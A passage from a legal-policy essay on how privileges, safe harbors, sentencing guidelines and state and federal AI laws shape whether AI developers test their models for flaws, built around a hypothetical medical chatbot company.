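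Companies have asked courts to protect investigations directly, under the self-critical analysis privilege. It comes from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge protected the minutes of meetings where doctors reviewed patients' deaths. He thought the doctors would not criticize one another frankly if the minutes could be used in a lawsuit. Few courts have extended the privilege far beyond medicine, and many reject it.

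In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect the minutes of a ship's safety committee from disclosure to an injured seaman. It thought companies would hold routine safety reviews anyway, to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow. That assumption is reasonable if a company is liable for accidents regardless of what it knew. It may be wrong if liability depends on what the company knew, because a review can then create liability that the company didn't have before.

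By August 2001, 25 states had passed laws making environmental audits privileged, according to a list by Pfaff and colleagues, and 20 of those states also offered some immunity from penalties. The EPA opposed these laws because it thought they allowed too much secrecy, and it threatened to take back regulatory powers from states that adopted them.

The evidence on whether these laws worked is mixed. In the late 1990s the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed officials at 988 manufacturing facilities and found little evidence that the laws increased auditing or disclosure. Short and Toffel used records of actual disclosures and found that facilities were more likely to report violations where they had immunity. Immunity may matter more to companies than secrecy, because a privilege doesn't protect them from a fine if the regulator discovers the violation another way.

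### Penalties that depend on whether the company looked

The guidelines federal judges use to calculate criminal fines for organizations already favor companies that report wrongdoing over companies that avoid learning of it. A company starts with a culpability score of five. If it has at least 5,000 employees, it gets five more points when a senior executive took part in the offense, condoned it or was "willfully ignorant" of it. It loses five points if it promptly reports its own offense, cooperates and accepts responsibility.

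The score sets the range of multipliers the judge can apply to the base fine. The range is 2 to 4 for a score of 10 or more, and 0.05 to 0.2 for a score of zero or less. If the base fine were $10 million, the large company with a willfully ignorant executive would face a fine of $20 million to $40 million, while one that reported itself and had no such executive would face $500,000 to $2 million.

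The guidelines also define willful ignorance more broadly than *Global-Tech* defines willful blindness. An executive is willfully ignorant if he knew of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to investigate but didn't investigate. If this standard applied to the chatbot company, the head of product who canceled an evaluation after a warning would have difficulty defending himself by saying he thought the danger was unlikely.

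A company can lose three more points for having an effective program to prevent and detect violations. But judges gave this credit to only 11 of the 4,946 organizations they sentenced from 1992 to 2021. Prosecutors may decline to charge companies that have good programs, so this figure could understate how much the programs help. Still, a manager deciding whether to fund a program could not count on the credit.

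A safe harbor, which reduces or removes liability for those who meet stated conditions, changes the earlier calculation for the chatbot company only modestly. Looking cost the company 3, in millions of dollars, and 1 of that was the expected penalty for harm that remained after the repair. Suppose a safe harbor removes that penalty for a company that repairs the flaw in good faith. Looking then costs

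1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.

If *w* is the chance that a court finds willful blindness, not looking costs the company 10*w* on average. The safe harbor lowers the cost of looking from 3 to 2, so looking becomes worthwhile when *w* exceeds 20% instead of 30%. But if ignorance carries no penalty, *w* is zero, and the company still saves 2 by not looking.

A safe harbor therefore works best alongside a rule that makes ignorance expensive. Legislators could combine them in a schedule like this one:

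| What the developer did | Extra damages, beyond compensation |
|---|---|
| Ran a competent test, found the flaw and repaired it promptly | None |
| Ran a competent test that missed the flaw | None |
| Never ran a test that a careful developer would have run | Moderate |
| Found the flaw and left it alone | Highest |

Under the schedule, nobody would have to prove what an executive suspected, but courts would have to decide which tests were competent. A developer that had asked its chatbot 50 easy questions would claim to belong in the second row, unless a regulator had set a minimum test. Legislators would also have to decide whether developers should compensate users for harm that remains after a repair. Under the schedule they would, whereas the safe harbor in the calculation leaves those users with nothing.

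### Laws and bills for AI developers

Texas already has a law that rewards testing. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make its system misbehave. The state must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Fines are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

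But most of the act's bans apply only to companies that intend harm, for example by building a system to encourage suicide. The chatbot company never meant to mislead anyone about drugs, so it faced no penalty under the act and would gain nothing from the act's protection. Injured users can't sue under the act either. Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination, as originally passed, required more of companies. It offered a defense only to those that corrected the violations they found and followed a recognized framework for managing risk.

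In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would shield developers from certain lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI systems to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing how its model works, what its limits are and how it performed in tests. The shield would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. The bill might cover a pharmacist's use of the medical chatbot, but it would not cover a patient's own use.

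The RISE Act would also require a developer to update its documents within 30 days of discovering an important new failure. That gives developers a reason to disclose the failures they find, but a developer that finds none has nothing to update. Unless the required documents include results from honesty tests, a developer could keep the shield without testing for honesty.

An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have given developers more protection while requiring less of them. They would not have been liable for disasters, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. A developer that never investigated a danger might find it easier to deny recklessness than one whose researchers had described the danger in an email. Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315,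 in July.

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane proposes that the law start by presuming that AI behavior is unpredictable and that AI does not belong in decisions that could seriously hurt people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full analysis of how its model behaves, with data and code that others can check, and by having independent testers test the model on a representative sample of real uses. The chatbot company would have to show results for worried patients as well as exam questions.

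This proposal avoids the main weakness of a simple safe harbor, because a developer that doesn't look remains at a disadvantage in court. But nobody can describe everything a general chatbot might do, so courts would have to decide how much testing was enough. A published analysis could also give plaintiffs' lawyers a list of flaws to sue over, unless the law limited how they could use it.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends requiring developers to disclose severe incidents and having the standards agency NIST run a voluntary, anonymized incident database modeled on the aviation reporting system. The paper also suggests that insurers could require a structured technical report before settling a major claim. This would give developers a financial reason to produce the kind of document that lawyers often tell cyberattack investigators not to write.

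Outside researchers need a different kind of protection, because many AI companies' terms of service forbid the tests they want to run. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues propose that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith testing, provided the researchers disclose problems responsibly. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting such research from the law against bypassing technical locks, so researchers still depend heavily on companies' permission.

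Protecting outside researchers would also weaken the developer's incentive to avoid testing its own model. If a university researcher is allowed to ask the medical chatbot thousands of neutral questions and publish the contradictions, the company gains less by not asking those questions itself.

Sometimes a criminal law deters testing. In Britain, a developer that checked whether its model would generate sexual images of children risked committing a crime by creating them. Like the *Prodigy* ruling, the rule discouraged the companies best placed to find a problem from looking for it. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorized developers and child-protection groups run these tests.

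### When protection shields known harms

The history of Section 230 also shows how such a protection can go too far. In April 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, somebody posted fake advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the attack and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and complained to the company repeatedly, but more advertisements appeared. He sued the company, arguing that even a distributor is responsible for defamation it knows about.

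He lost in 1997. According to FindLaw, the federal appeals court read Section 230 to bar claims against distributors as well as publishers. The court reasoned in part that if companies became liable once they learned of a defamatory post, they would stop investigating their users' posts, because investigating would only create liability sooner. Removing that incentive also meant protecting a company that had allegedly known about the posts and done too little.

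A safe harbor for chatbots could produce a similar result. The company might run an honesty evaluation, learn about the two drugs, file the report under a privilege and keep selling the chatbot. The user would be worse off than if the company had never looked, because she would still have been injured and could no longer use the company's knowledge to win punitive damages.

The EPA's conditions address much of this objection. Suppose the company confirmed the problem on March 10. Under the EPA's deadlines, it would have to tell a regulator by March 31 and finish the repair by May 9. If it waited for its summer release, it would lose the protection. Telling the regulator would also let someone outside the company check the repair and warn other developers whose chatbots might give the same answer. The exclusion for repeated violations would stop the company from getting a new waiver each time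 the same problem returned.

A safe harbor also needs conditions that protect victims. It could remove only punitive damages, so that an injured user could still recover her hospital bills. It could also require the company to keep the old model and the logs, so that her expert could test the model even if its engineers' analysis stayed confidential.

Each condition makes the offer less attractive to companies. Reporting to a regulator is a serious deterrent if other agencies or plaintiffs' lawyers can easily get the report. A short repair deadline could also encourage a quick patch that suppresses one answer about one pair of drugs without fixing the cause. Developers would need to be able to ask for more time, perhaps in return for warning users or blocking the dangerous answers until the repair was finished.

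An exception for knowing violations needs careful wording, because any company that looks for flaws and finds one then knows about it. If knowledge alone ended the protection, only companies that found nothing would be protected. The exception should apply to a company that hid a flaw it knew about before entering the program, or that failed to repair a flaw by the deadline.
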